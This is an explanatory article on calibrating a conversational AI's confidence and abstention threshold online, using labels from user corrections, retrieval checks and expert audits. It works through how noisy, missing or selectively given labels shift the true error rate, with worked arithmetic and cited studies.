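# User corrections, retrieval checks and expert review as labels for calibrating conversational AI

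## What is an online calibration loop, and why does it need labels?

A conversational assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions in ordinary language. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so developers try to attach a confidence to each answer, which is an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. They can ask the model to state a number, ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. The assistant can then show the confidence to the user or use it to decide whether to answer.

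Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a calibrated assistant gives at 80% confidence, 80% are correct. This is a property of many answers together, since a single answer is simply right or wrong and cannot show whether 0.8 was a good number for it. To measure calibration, developers sort answers into bands of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, with each band weighted by its size:

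ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |share correct − mean confidence|

Here is an invented case with 1,000 answers.

| Confidence band | Answers | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.060 |

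The last column sums to an ECE of 0.10, so confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. Confidence is slightly too low in the lowest band and too high in the other two. These errors do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on recalibrating language models that grade other models' work, points out that ECE with fixed bands can be substantially biased and depends on where the band edges fall. ECE can also be zero when the confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to doubt. In the table, 680 of the 1,000 answers are correct, so an assistant that attached 0.68 to every answer would have an ECE of zero. So would an assistant that used 0.55, 0.60 and 0.78 for the three bands. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0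 for wrong), is about 0.218 for the constant and 0.207 for the banded version, where lower is better. The paper puts the Brier score first and ECE second for this sort of reason.

The assistant's logs supply every column of the table except the share correct and any columns calculated from it. Those require a person or program to judge whether each answer was right. This judgment is called a label, and it may be wrong.

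### Calibrating once, and calibrating in use

Developers usually collect labels before launch. They run the assistant on questions with known answers, use the results to fit a correction to its confidence scores or choose a cut-off for answering, and then freeze that correction or cut-off. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) describe a careful way to choose the cut-off in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. For each candidate cut-off, the developer counts the errors among the test answers that would pass it and computes a statistical upper bound on the error rate. The developer then picks the most permissive cut-off whose bound stays within the allowed error rate. The resulting guarantee is valid if later questions come from the same source as the test questions.

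A threshold frozen after calibration can fail when the mix of questions changes. When Salem and colleagues moderately changed the mix of question groups between calibration and testing, errors within groups exceeded the error budget in up to 47% of trials. They used small models and multiple-choice questions, so the exact figure will not carry over to a large commercial assistant. The same problem probably will, because a threshold that suits an even mix of easy and hard questions is too lenient for the hard ones, and errors rise as hard questions become more common. Separate thresholds for each group removed the violations in the best cases, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

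Developers also cannot assume that an old correction still fits after they change the model under an assistant. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined predictors that estimate, partway through a task, whether an AI agent will succeed, and applied them to models held out from calibration. Even after a correction for each model's overall success rate, calibration gaps of 0.10 or more remained for GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

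*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates a model without labels, using the agreement among its answers. The method held up fairly well when the language changed between calibration and test, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.14 for raw word probabilities. But the paper notes that any such shift voids the method's formal guarantee, so the developer needs labels from the new setting to tell whether the calibration still holds there.

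The alternative is to keep calibrating while the system is in use. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) lists retrained upstream models and changing user behaviour among the ordinary reasons why data drift in production, and a public assistant has both. The paper builds on a method from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of candidates large enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. Gibbs and Candès adjust the size of the set during use, making the next set wider after each miss and a little narrower after each hit.

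Gibbs and Candès tried this on the daily volatility of share prices. The fixed version strayed far from its 90% target for long stretches, and its intervals failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version stayed as close to 90% as chance variation would allow. The contrast is sharper than average because, as Gibbs and Candès say, they chose the four stocks they show, out of twelve, because the fixed method clearly failed on them. Applying the result to chat also calls for caution, because the exact correct answer is available from the market every day for free, while conversations come with no correct answers.

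### A threshold that moves

Consider an assistant that answers when its confidence is at least τ, the abstention threshold, and otherwise tells the user that it does not know. Its operator picks a target error rate α, the share of wrong answers, among those given, that the operator will accept. After each answer that gets a label, the software applies one rule:

τ ← τ + η(e − α)

Here e is 1 if the label marks the answer wrong and 0 otherwise, and η is a small positive step size. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.01, a "wrong" label raises τ by 0.009 and a "right" label lowers it by 0.001. Nine "right" labels therefore cancel one "wrong" label, which is the ratio expected at a 10% error rate. This is about the simplest online calibration loop, and Angelopoulos and colleagues use an update of the same form to adjust the size of their prediction sets.

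The reason it works takes two lines of algebra. Suppose that T answers get labels and that E of those labels say "wrong". Add up all the updates:

τ(end) − τ(start) = η(E − αT)

Divide both sides by ηT:

E/T − α = (τ(end) − τ(start)) / (ηT)

The left-hand side is the distance between the reported error rate and the target. While τ stays between 0 and 1, the difference on the right is at most 1 in size, so the distance is at most 1/(ηT), which shrinks as labels accumulate. With η = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.10 after 1,000 labels and at most 0.01 after 10,000. If τ starts at 0.70 and is 0.76 after 1,000 labels, then E − 100 = 6, so 106 answers were reported wrong and the reported error rate is 10.6%.

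This argument assumes nothing about the questions, the users or the model. The questions can get harder, or the operator can replace the model overnight, without changing the sum. The argument does require τ to stay in range. In conformal prediction this is guaranteed because a wide enough set contains every possible answer and cannot miss. The adjustments therefore reverse at the edge, and Gibbs and Candès prove that their parameter never goes more than one step outside 0 to 1. An assistant that either answers or abstains has no such guarantee. Once τ rises above 1, the assistant stops answering, no labels arrive, and τ stays where it is. If the assistant's reported error rate is below α even when it answers everything, τ will fall below 0 and the reported rate will settle under the target, which should not be a problem. Between 0 and 1, raising τ has to reduce errors, so the confidence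 scores must at least roughly rank good answers above bad ones.

A larger step size η gives a tighter bound, but it also makes τ fluctuate more, so the assistant's strictness can change from hour to hour. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because it was fairly stable and still adapted to the shifts they saw. Even a well-chosen step controls only the long-run average error rate. A month at 20% errors followed by a month at zero meets a 10% target, although users in the first month saw twice the target rate.

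The loop described here also leaves the confidence scores unchanged. Its guarantee covers the answers as a group ("about nine in ten are right"), which is weaker than guaranteeing that every score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that the same summing argument works for the scores. The developer adds a running correction to each prediction and adjusts that correction by a fixed fraction of the latest error. The average prediction then approaches the average outcome, whatever the data. Developers can also do this for separate groups of cases. This falls short of full calibration, because a group's average can be correct even when its high scores are overconfident and its low scores are underconfident.

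Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, describe the published system closest to this assistant. It answers when its confidence clears a threshold, learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and limits the share of wrong answers among those given. Instead of using the one-line rule, it keeps a weight for each threshold in a fixed grid, draws a threshold at random for each question, and lowers the weights of thresholds that do badly. If the assistant answered with confidence 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have allowed the same answer, so the user's rating applies to all of them. With 100 thresholds, this cuts the bound on the extra loss incurred while learning by a factor of about ten. The excess error rate shrinks as 1/√T, which is slower than the 1/T above, but the guarantee does not depend on τ happening to stay in range.

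Their set-up defines the thumb as agreeing with the truth, but the derivation above applies only to the reported error rate. E counts answers labelled "wrong", whether or not they are wrong, and the algebra holds however the labels relate to the truth. If users objected to one answer in ten at random, without reading any of them, the reported error rate would meet its 10% target whatever the true rate was. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, observe that the standard guarantee relies on correct feedback and that authors often leave this assumption implicit. They list annotation noise, late or inconsistent supervision and unreliable automatic evaluation among the ways it fails in practice, all of which a conversational assistant can expect.

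### What conversation adds

Some questions have no single right answer at the moment the user asks them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, studied this with guessing games in which a model names a city or an object from hints that arrive turn by turn. After the hints "Asia" and "inland", a guess of Bogor in Indonesia could be correct only by luck. They compared asking the model whether its answer is true with asking whether the information so far is sufficient to make it the only correct answer. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, guessed objects, it was right about 25% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 68 percentage points on average. The sufficiency question reduced the gap to 41 points and agreement between repeated samples reduced it to 18, but in the city game agreement did not rise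 reliably as hints accumulated.

This raises a question about the loop's labels, since a lucky guess gets e = 0 just as a well-founded answer does. Requests for advice or judgments of taste are harder still, because there may be no fact for a label to record. An operator has to decide in advance whether to include such answers in the loop.

Confidence must also be calibrated at every turn of a conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this with ECE@T, the ECE of the answers at turn T alone. They asked three small open models factual questions, then urged them to change their answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on the trivia set TriviaQA, with confidence taken from the likelihood of the generated words, ECE rose from 6.4% at the first turn to 26.4% at the second. Over all turns together it was only 9.4%, which obscured the rise.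 In nearly a quarter of the conversations where confidence rose after the pushback, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The size of the effect may well be different in current assistants, because these models date from 2024 and ordinary users don't push back in every conversation, but pooling the turns can obscure such a rise in any model. Likewise, a single τ for all turns can hold the overall error rate at α while second-turn answers fail far more often.

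The same researchers also trained a small add-on model to read confidence from the language model's internal state, with a separate accuracy target for each turn. This reduced the second-turn error on TriviaQA to 2.3%, and the add-on model worked on two other question sets with little loss. Training it required labels from later turns as well as from first answers.

Their method gives one confidence per turn, and they exclude long answers with many claims, which assistants often write. If an answer makes ten claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the whole answer is free of error only about 60% of the time. Such answers meet an α of 0.10 if error is measured per claim, but not if it is measured per answer. The operator therefore has to specify which unit e refers to for the rule to be meaningful, and label sources differ in the unit they naturally apply to.

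### Where the labels come from

The cheapest source of labels is the user, because the operator doesn't pay for corrections. A user correction is any reaction that the operator treats as a judgment of an answer: a thumbs-down, an objection, a better answer typed in reply, or the same question reworded. It usually concerns the answer as a whole, and most corrections arrive within the same conversation. These labels may be wrong, since people ask questions because they don't know the answer. Another concern, from the persuasion experiments, is that the message used as a label may also persuade the model to abandon a correct answer.

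In retrieval verification, a program checks the answer against documents that it finds by search. Typically it splits the answer into separate claims, looks for relevant passages and has a model judge whether they support each claim. The program can check every answer within seconds or minutes, whether or not the user reacted, and it suits long answers because it checks each claim separately. Its accuracy is limited by the documents it finds and the model that reads them.

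In an expert audit, qualified people review a sample of answers that the operator draws with known probabilities. A doctor might check fifty medical answers a week, or a lawyer twenty legal ones. The known probabilities distinguish an audit from informal expert review because they let the operator estimate the error rate of all answers from the sample. If reviewers see 2% of routine answers and 20% of medical ones, each routine answer in the sample represents fifty and each medical answer represents five.

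Five properties determine how useful a source is to the loop, including its delay, false-alarm rate and miss rate. Delay is the time between an answer and its label, during which the assistant keeps answering with the old τ. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of correct answers that the source marks wrong. If users object to 27 of 900 correct answers, a is 0.03. The miss rate, b, is the share of wrong answers that the source marks correct. If a checker passes 60 of 100 wrong answers, b is 0.6. The two rates have different denominators, and a source can have a very low false-alarm rate and a very high miss rate, or the reverse.

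Selective labelling means that an answer's chance of getting a label depends on the answer itself or on whether it was correct. This happens when users object only to the mistakes they notice, or when the assistant declines a question and so gets no label for it. Cost, the fifth property, includes reviewers' hours, computing and the patience of users asked for too many ratings. It limits how many labels the operator can collect when the setting changes, and *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives it as the reason for testing how well an old calibration works on new questions without new labels.

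## What happens when the labels are wrong?

The update rule controls only the reported error rate, so wrong labels can leave the true rate above or below α. The operator can calculate the true rate from the label source's false-alarm rate a and miss rate b.

### Where the threshold comes to rest

From here on, let e stand for the true error rate, the share of wrong answers among those given, rather than for a single label. The source catches a share 1 − b of the wrong answers and mistakenly marks a share a of the correct ones as wrong. Together these make up the reported rate:

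reported rate = e(1 − b) + (1 − e)a

The threshold τ stops drifting when the reported rate equals α. Setting the two equal and solving for e gives the resting point:

e = (α − a) / (1 − a − b)

This assumes that every answer gets a label and that a and b stay the same as τ changes. Neither assumption will hold exactly for a real assistant, but the formula gives the direction and rough size of the problem.

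With a target of 10% and a lenient source (a = 1%, b = 50%), the true error rate settles at 0.09/0.49, or about 18%. In 1,000 answers, 184 are wrong. The source flags 92 of them, along with 8 of the 816 correct answers, so the log contains 100 "wrong" labels and the loop looks exactly on target to the operator. The true error rate reaches 18% only if the assistant would be wrong at least that often when answering every question. If it would be wrong 15% of the time, the reported rate never gets above about 8%, so τ falls until the assistant answers everything, and the true error rate is 15%.

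A stricter source, with a = 5% and b = 10%, gives 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. Users see fewer errors than the operator was willing to accept, but the assistant declines questions it could have answered within the target.

With a = 12% the formula has no valid solution, because even if every answer were correct, 12% of the labels would be "wrong", which is above the 10% target. At a step size of 0.01, τ rises by at least 0.0002 per answer on average, so it climbs from 0.9 to 1 in at most about 500 answers, and the assistant then stops answering permanently.

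The two kinds of label error can also cancel. At a 10% error target, there are nine correct answers for every wrong one, so the loop still reaches its target when the miss rate is nine times the false-alarm rate, for example a = 1% and b = 9%. A small false-alarm rate therefore has as much effect as a much larger miss rate.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) found label errors in a system that uses language models to translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The system writes fifty candidate queries for each question and uses the share that return the most common result as its confidence. It abstains below a threshold chosen so that at most 10% of all questions get a wrong answer. The usual label comes from running the query on a single example database and comparing the result with that of a reference query. Two queries with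 different meanings can return the same table by chance, so some wrong answers are labelled correct. Two SQL experts who judged the answers without seeing those labels found that one model answered 20.0% of questions wrongly and another 17.2%, against the nominal 10%. The threshold was fixed in advance, but a loop that updated it would rely on the same labels.

A stricter check, which requires the two queries to agree on many databases, made mistakes in both directions. When it was applied to the model XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-32B, the experts judged 17.7% of the answers it accepted to be wrong, and only 36.8% of those it rejected. The check accepted about 86% of this model's answers, so by rough arithmetic it missed about 75% of the wrong answers and rejected about 11% of the correct ones. If that 11% false-alarm rate held at every confidence level, the one-line rule with a 10% target would stop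 the assistant from answering at all.

### Confidence scores fitted to wrong labels

A developer who fits confidence scores to these labels has a related problem, because the scores come to predict how often the source approves an answer. If a share c of the answers in some band are correct, then

share reported right = c(1 − a) + (1 − c)b

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version in which the two rates may vary from case to case. For the lenient source, with a = 1% and b = 50%, the formula gives the following.

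| Answers truly correct | Answers reported right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 74.5% |
| 80% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 99.0% |

The assistant would give a confidence of about 0.75 to answers that are right half the time, and 0.5 to answers that are never right. If the developer computed the expected calibration error from the same labels, it would not reveal this, because the confidence scores match those labels perfectly. The Brier score would not reveal it either, because it is best when the confidence scores match the frequencies in the labels.

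As long as a + b is less than 1, answers with a higher true chance of being correct still get higher fitted scores, so their ranking doesn't change. Menon and colleagues show that this also holds under some kinds of noise that vary from case to case, including noise that is heaviest where the right label is least certain. That pattern is plausible for human labellers, who make more mistakes on hard cases.

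Cut-offs are less robust. Suppose the source flips 10% of labels in each direction. An answer with a true chance of 0.9 then gets a fitted score of 0.82, and only an answer that is certain to be correct reaches 0.9. An operator who sets the cut-off at 0.9 on the fitted scale, intending to accept answers with at least a 90% chance of being right, would reject almost all of them. Menon and colleagues prove that when the two flip rates are equal, 50% is the only cut-off that is the same on the fitted scale as on the true one.

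A developer who knows a and b can run the formula backwards:

c = (share reported right − b) / (1 − a − b)

For a fitted score of 0.745 this gives 0.245/0.49 = 0.5, the true value. In the thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) uses the same idea to correct temperature scaling for wrong labels. Temperature scaling is a common method that divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number to make it more or less confident. Penso tests the correction on medical and other images, with noise rates that are either given or estimated, and suggests that calibration is more sensitive to label noise than training is. If so, labels that were good enough to train a model may not be good enough to calibrate it.

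### Wrong labels in a running loop

The resting point describes the long run under steady error rates. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that covers any finite period and any pattern of wrong labels. They study the adaptive loop of Gibbs and Candès, where the label reports whether the set of candidates contained the truth. Write F for the number of false alarms in T rounds, where the set contained the truth but the label reports a failure, and M for the number of failures that the labels conceal. Then the distance between the true error rate and α is at most

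(B + η)/(ηT) + |F − M|/T + max{αM, (1 − α)F}/T

B is the largest value the score compared with the threshold can take, which is 1 if the score is a probability. The first term comes from the start-up period and remains even with perfect labels. With η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, it is about one percentage point.

The middle term is the imbalance between the two kinds of label error. False alarms push the threshold towards caution and concealed failures push it towards leniency, so equal numbers cancel out. With the lenient source above, 10,000 answers would include about 82 false alarms and 918 concealed failures. The difference of 836, or 8.4 percentage points, accounts for the whole gap between the 18.4% true error rate and the 10% target.

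The last term accounts for drift in the threshold. Correct labels bring the threshold back whenever it leaves its normal range, but wrong labels can keep pushing it further out. In the lenient example, this term adds 0.9 points. The full bound is about 10.3 points, while the actual gap is 8.4.

Label errors cancel out only when the two kinds are equal in number, not just in rate. If 10% of labels flip at random while the loop is meeting a 10% failure target, 10,000 rounds produce 900 false alarms and only 100 concealed failures. Random noise therefore makes the loop too cautious.

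Wang and colleagues show this on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. They ran the loop over the 10,000 test images with a target of 90% coverage, meaning that nine sets in ten should contain the right class, and averaged the results over 10,000 repetitions. With randomly flipped labels, coverage settled close to 100% because the sets grew towards including all 100 classes, which made them useless. This is consistent with the resting-point formula, in which the true error rate falls to 5.6% when a = b = 5% and to zero when both are 10%. Above 10%, the formula has no solution.

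Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025) give exact figures for a different kind of noise on the same images in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*. They replaced some of the correct classes with classes drawn at random. The table shows their results for a 90% target and a constant step size, averaged over four ways of scoring the candidates. The corrected loop uses the known noise rate to subtract the expected effect of the random labels.

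| Labels replaced | Coverage gap | Classes per set | Gap, corrected loop | Classes per set, corrected loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 points | 11.9 | 0.4 points | 7.8 |
| 10% | 7.1 points | 21.8 | 0.3 points | 8.8 |
| 15% | 8.0 points | 37.0 | 0.5 points | 9.4 |

These figures let us check the resting-point formula. At 5% noise, the sets hold about 12 of the 100 classes, so a random class falls outside the set 88% of the time. This makes *a* about 4.4% and *b* about 0.6%, which gives a predicted gap of 4.1 points, close to the measured 3.9. The formula predicts gaps of 7.6 points at 10% noise and 9.4 at 15%, overshooting the measured gap by more as noise increases.

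Larger sets also kept this loop from escalating indefinitely at 15% noise, because a random class is more likely to fall inside a larger set, which makes false alarms rarer. An assistant that gives one answer or none lacks this limit because it can't offer a larger set of answers.

All of these loop experiments used images, not dialogue, and added artificial noise. Real users and automatic checkers probably don't make mistakes at random, so the gaps won't be the same size for an assistant. The arithmetic of false alarms and misses still applies, because it doesn't depend on what the labels are about.

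### Filtering and active compensation

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. One, filtering, overrides labels that cannot be true. If the threshold has risen above B, the set contains every candidate, so a label that reports a failure must be false. The software ignores that label and lowers the threshold as it would after a success. If the threshold has fallen below zero, the set is empty and must have failed, so the software raises the threshold whatever the label. The operator must know the range of the scores but doesn't need clean labels.

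Filtering removes the drift term from the bound but does not correct the imbalance that builds up while the threshold is inside its normal range. On CIFAR-100, filtering considerably reduced the excess caution, but coverage still rose above the target as the flips became more frequent.

Only half of this works for a question-answering assistant. When τ is above 1, the assistant declines everything, and the operator could have the software lower τ slightly after each declined question. That would keep the assistant in the 12% example from declining questions forever, but τ would then stay near 1, and the assistant would alternate between answering a few questions and declining them all. When τ is below 0, the assistant answers everything, which doesn't by itself show whether any particular answer is right.

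Active compensation adds an estimate of how often labels flip. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the software uses the first 50 rounds as probes, outputting the full set of classes 45 times and an empty set five times. The correct label for each probe is known in advance, so any other label is a flip. This split keeps the error rate among the probes at the 10% target. If ten of the 50 labels are flipped, the estimated flip probability p is (10 + 0.5)/(50 + 1), or about 0.21.

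After the probes, the software corrects each label before using it. The correction amounts to replacing the label, 1 for wrong and 0 for right, with

(label − p) / (1 − 2p)

With a flip rate of p = 0.2, a "wrong" label counts as 1.33 and a "right" label as −0.33. If the true error rate is 10%, 26% of the labels will be "wrong", and the corrected values will average 0.26 × 1.33 − 0.74 × 0.33 = 0.10, which matches the true rate. In the experiments, the correction kept coverage close to 90% at every flip rate tried, almost as well as when the software was given the true p. Results varied more between repetitions as p approached 0.5, where a label carries no information and the formula divides by zero.

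This version assumes that flips are independent, that p stays constant after the probes, and that both kinds of flip are equally likely. Wang and colleagues also handle flips that come in long runs. For these, the software probes at regular intervals and assumes that labels stay as reliable, or as reversed, as they were at the latest probe. Wang and colleagues tested this method on 15,557 photographs rated for visual appeal. Half of the labels were wrong overall, but frequent probes kept coverage near its target because each probe revealed whether the current run of labels was reversed. With less frequent probes, the estimates became outdated and coverage drifted upwards.

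The method is hard to use in conversation mainly because of the probes. A set of all 100 classes always contains the right one, but no reply to an arbitrary question is guaranteed to be right. The nearest substitute is a question whose answer the operator already knows. The operator can easily test an automatic checker with known right and wrong answers, but testing users this way would mean deliberately giving some of them false information. The assumption of equal flip rates is also doubtful, since a user who rarely objects to a correct answer may still overlook many wrong ones. The operator would have to estimate the two rates, a and b, separately, and five deliberately wrong answers are far too few to estimate b.

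### Correcting for known error rates

If the operator does know a and b, the same correction works with unequal rates. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true error rate = (reported error rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. The formula gives an unbiased estimate if the two rates are exactly right, but in practice the developer has to estimate them from a separate set of answers that people have labelled.

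The simplest way to use the correction in the loop is to change the target for the reported error rate. To get a true error rate of α, the operator aims for a reported rate of α(1 − b) + (1 − α)a. For a true rate of 10%, the operator aims for 5.9% with the lenient source (a = 1%, b = 50%) and 13.5% with the stricter one (a = 5%, b = 10%). Even a source with a = 12% and b = 10% becomes usable, because the operator aims for 19.8% and the assistant keeps answering.

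The operator cannot work out a and b from the loop's own log. The log contains only the reported error rate, which depends on a, b and the true error rate, and which the loop drives to its target. A log that settles at 10% is consistent with perfect labels and a true error rate of 10%, with the lenient source and 18%, or with the stricter source and 6%. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs to have some answers checked independently of the label source, for example by using questions with known answers or having experts review a sample.

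The sample used to measure the labels' error rates also has to be large enough. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid HIV test. An earlier study had found that the test was positive for 94.1% of infected women and negative for 96.9% of uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive.

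False alarms matter most when true errors are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. If the true error rate and the false-alarm rate are both 1%, there are about as many false reports as true errors. The correction also gives a negative estimate when the reported rate is below the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model's false-alarm rate was 3.2%, and the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the reported rate was lower than that.

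When a source misses most errors, 1 − a − b is small, and dividing by it magnifies every sampling error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case among AI agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch, the language model that checked the conversations reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The model's miss rate was around 80%, but correcting for it does not recover the missed defects, because the formula returns zero or less when the model reports none.

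The measured rates must also apply to the answers the loop uses. Edwards and colleagues call this transportability, and consider the lack of suitable information about error rates perhaps the largest barrier to using the estimator. If the operator measures the miss rate b on easy questions, where mistakes are obvious, the result will be too low for the hard questions that produce most of the errors. Rates measured on one model's answers apply to another's only if the label source treats both alike, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* states as an assumption. A miss rate can also rise over months even if the model doesn't change. Suppose an operator sets the reported target to 5.9% because b was 50% when last measured, but b has since risen to 70%. The true error rate settles near 17% while the reported rate stays at 5.9%.

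## What happens when labels are missing or late?

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, a true error rate of 10%. Users object to 30 of the wrong answers, praise 18 of the 900 correct ones, and say nothing about the other 952. For simplicity, assume that no user objects to a correct answer or praises a wrong one. An operator who counts silence as approval would estimate an error rate of 3% (30/1,000), while one who counts only the answers that got a reaction would estimate 62.5% (30/48).

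These reactions are all accurate, but both estimates fail because of selective labelling: users reacted to 30% of the wrong answers and only 2% of the correct ones. A calibration loop with a 10% target error rate would miss its target in opposite directions depending on how it treats silence. If it counts silence as approval, the labels contain no false alarms but miss 70% of wrong answers, so the loop settles at a true error rate of 0.10/0.30, or 33%. If it skips unrated answers, it settles where 10% of the rated answers are wrong, at a true error rate of about 0.7%. The assistant would have to decline most questions to reach that rate, and even then it might not.

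### Weighting labels by their chance of arriving

An operator who knew the two reaction rates could recover the truth with inverse-probability weighting, which divides each label by the probability that it would arrive. The 30 objections then stand for 30/0.30 = 100 wrong answers and the 18 praises for 18/0.02 = 900 correct ones, which gives 10%. In the loop, the update becomes

τ ← τ + η(e − α)/p

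where e is again the label on a single answer (1 for wrong, 0 for right) and p is the probability that this label would arrive. An objection now raises τ by 3η and a praise lowers it by 5η. Thirty objections and eighteen praises cancel exactly, so the loop rests at a true error rate of 10%.

The weights also magnify the effect of chance. Each praise counts as fifty answers, so if 24 users gave praise instead of 18, which is well within ordinary variation, the estimated error rate would drop from 10% to 7.7%. With η = 0.01, a single praise lowers τ by 0.05, compared with 0.001 before weighting, so the operator needs a much smaller step size.

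Finding the probabilities is harder because there are three unknowns and the log provides only two figures: 3% of answers drew an objection and 1.8% drew praise. Each row of this table would produce those percentages on average.

| True error rate | Wrong answers that draw an objection | Correct answers that draw praise |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 30% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 6% | 3.6% |
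| 98.2% | 3.1% | 100% |

*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) proves a general version of this for forecasts whose outcomes only sometimes become known. It builds on a bound that the economist Charles Manski published in 1989. If the forecaster sees a share π of the outcomes, and a share m of those are errors, the true error rate lies between πm and πm + (1 − π). In the example, π = 0.048 and m = 0.625, so the range is 3% to 98.2%, as in the table. Every value in the range is consistent with the observations, and collecting more observations of the same kind doesn't narrow the range.

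If we assume that every outcome is equally likely to be seen, whether the answer was right or wrong, the error rate among the seen outcomes equals the true rate. The loop then works, but slowly, because the bound shrinks with the number of labels rather than the number of answers. At 48 labels per 1,000 answers, the operator would need about 208,000 answers to collect the 10,000 labels that brought the simple loop within one percentage point of its target.

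When the assumption fails, the resulting bias, according to Tu and Giesecke, is the covariance between an outcome's chance of being seen and whether it is an error, divided by π. In the example this is 0.0252/0.048, or 52.5 percentage points, which is the gap between 62.5% and 10%. But calculating the covariance requires the reaction rates, which the operator doesn't have.

Tu and Giesecke's own method calibrates forecasts for one unit, such as a household's electricity use, on similar units whose outcomes always arrive. In a test on hourly returns of American shares, they revealed the target's outcome in a fifth of the rounds and aimed for 90% coverage. For the worst-covered tenth of targets, borrowing from similar units and adapting together gave 84.8% coverage, against 63.6% for a fixed method. An operator could calibrate an assistant in the same way, using similar questions with known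 answers. But the operator would have to assume that the questions are similar enough, because Tu and Giesecke also prove that it is impossible to tell from the observed data how well the borrowed cases match the target.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call selective labelling "verification bias". It arises when doctors confirm the diagnosis for only some patients, and the choice depends on the result of the test under study. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described a correction that became standard.

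Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test is positive for 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors send all 170 patients who tested positive for a biopsy, but only a tenth of the 830 who tested negative. The biopsies find 82 ill patients, of whom 80 had tested positive, so the test appears to catch 98% of cases when it actually catches 80%. It also appears to clear only 47% of healthy patients (81 of 171), when the true figure is 90%. Researchers can correct both figures by counting each biopsied patient who tested negative ten times.

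The correction works because the doctors chose patients for biopsy by their test results, which were recorded. Among patients with the same result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to be ill than those who did not. If the doctors had also referred patients who looked unwell, without recording that, the correction would fail.

The same distinction applies to an assistant. If users rate 10% of answers about programming and 1% of all others, regardless of whether the answers are right, the operator can weight the ratings by topic, since the topic is in the log. The operator could also weight by confidence or answer length. But the operator can't weight this way when users object because an answer is wrong, since correctness is the missing information. An expert audit avoids this problem because the operator sets the probability that each answer is reviewed.

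### Refusals remove labels too

An assistant that declines everything gets no labels, so it never learns that it is too strict. Caution also slows learning in assistants that decline much less often.

If an assistant answers one question in fifty, always correctly, and users praise 2% of correct answers, one label arrives per 2,500 questions. With the unweighted rule, a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, each label lowers τ by 0.001, so lowering it by 0.1 would take 250,000 questions at that rate. If an assistant instead answers everything and is wrong 30% of the time, and users object to 9% of all answers and praise 1.4%, τ rises by 0.1 after about 130 questions. A threshold that is too strict is therefore corrected much more slowly than one that is too lenient, because it leaves users few answers to label. It can also hide improvements. If the operator installs a better model whose answers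 at 0.7 confidence are nearly always right, the labels won't reflect this while τ is 0.9, because the assistant withholds those answers.

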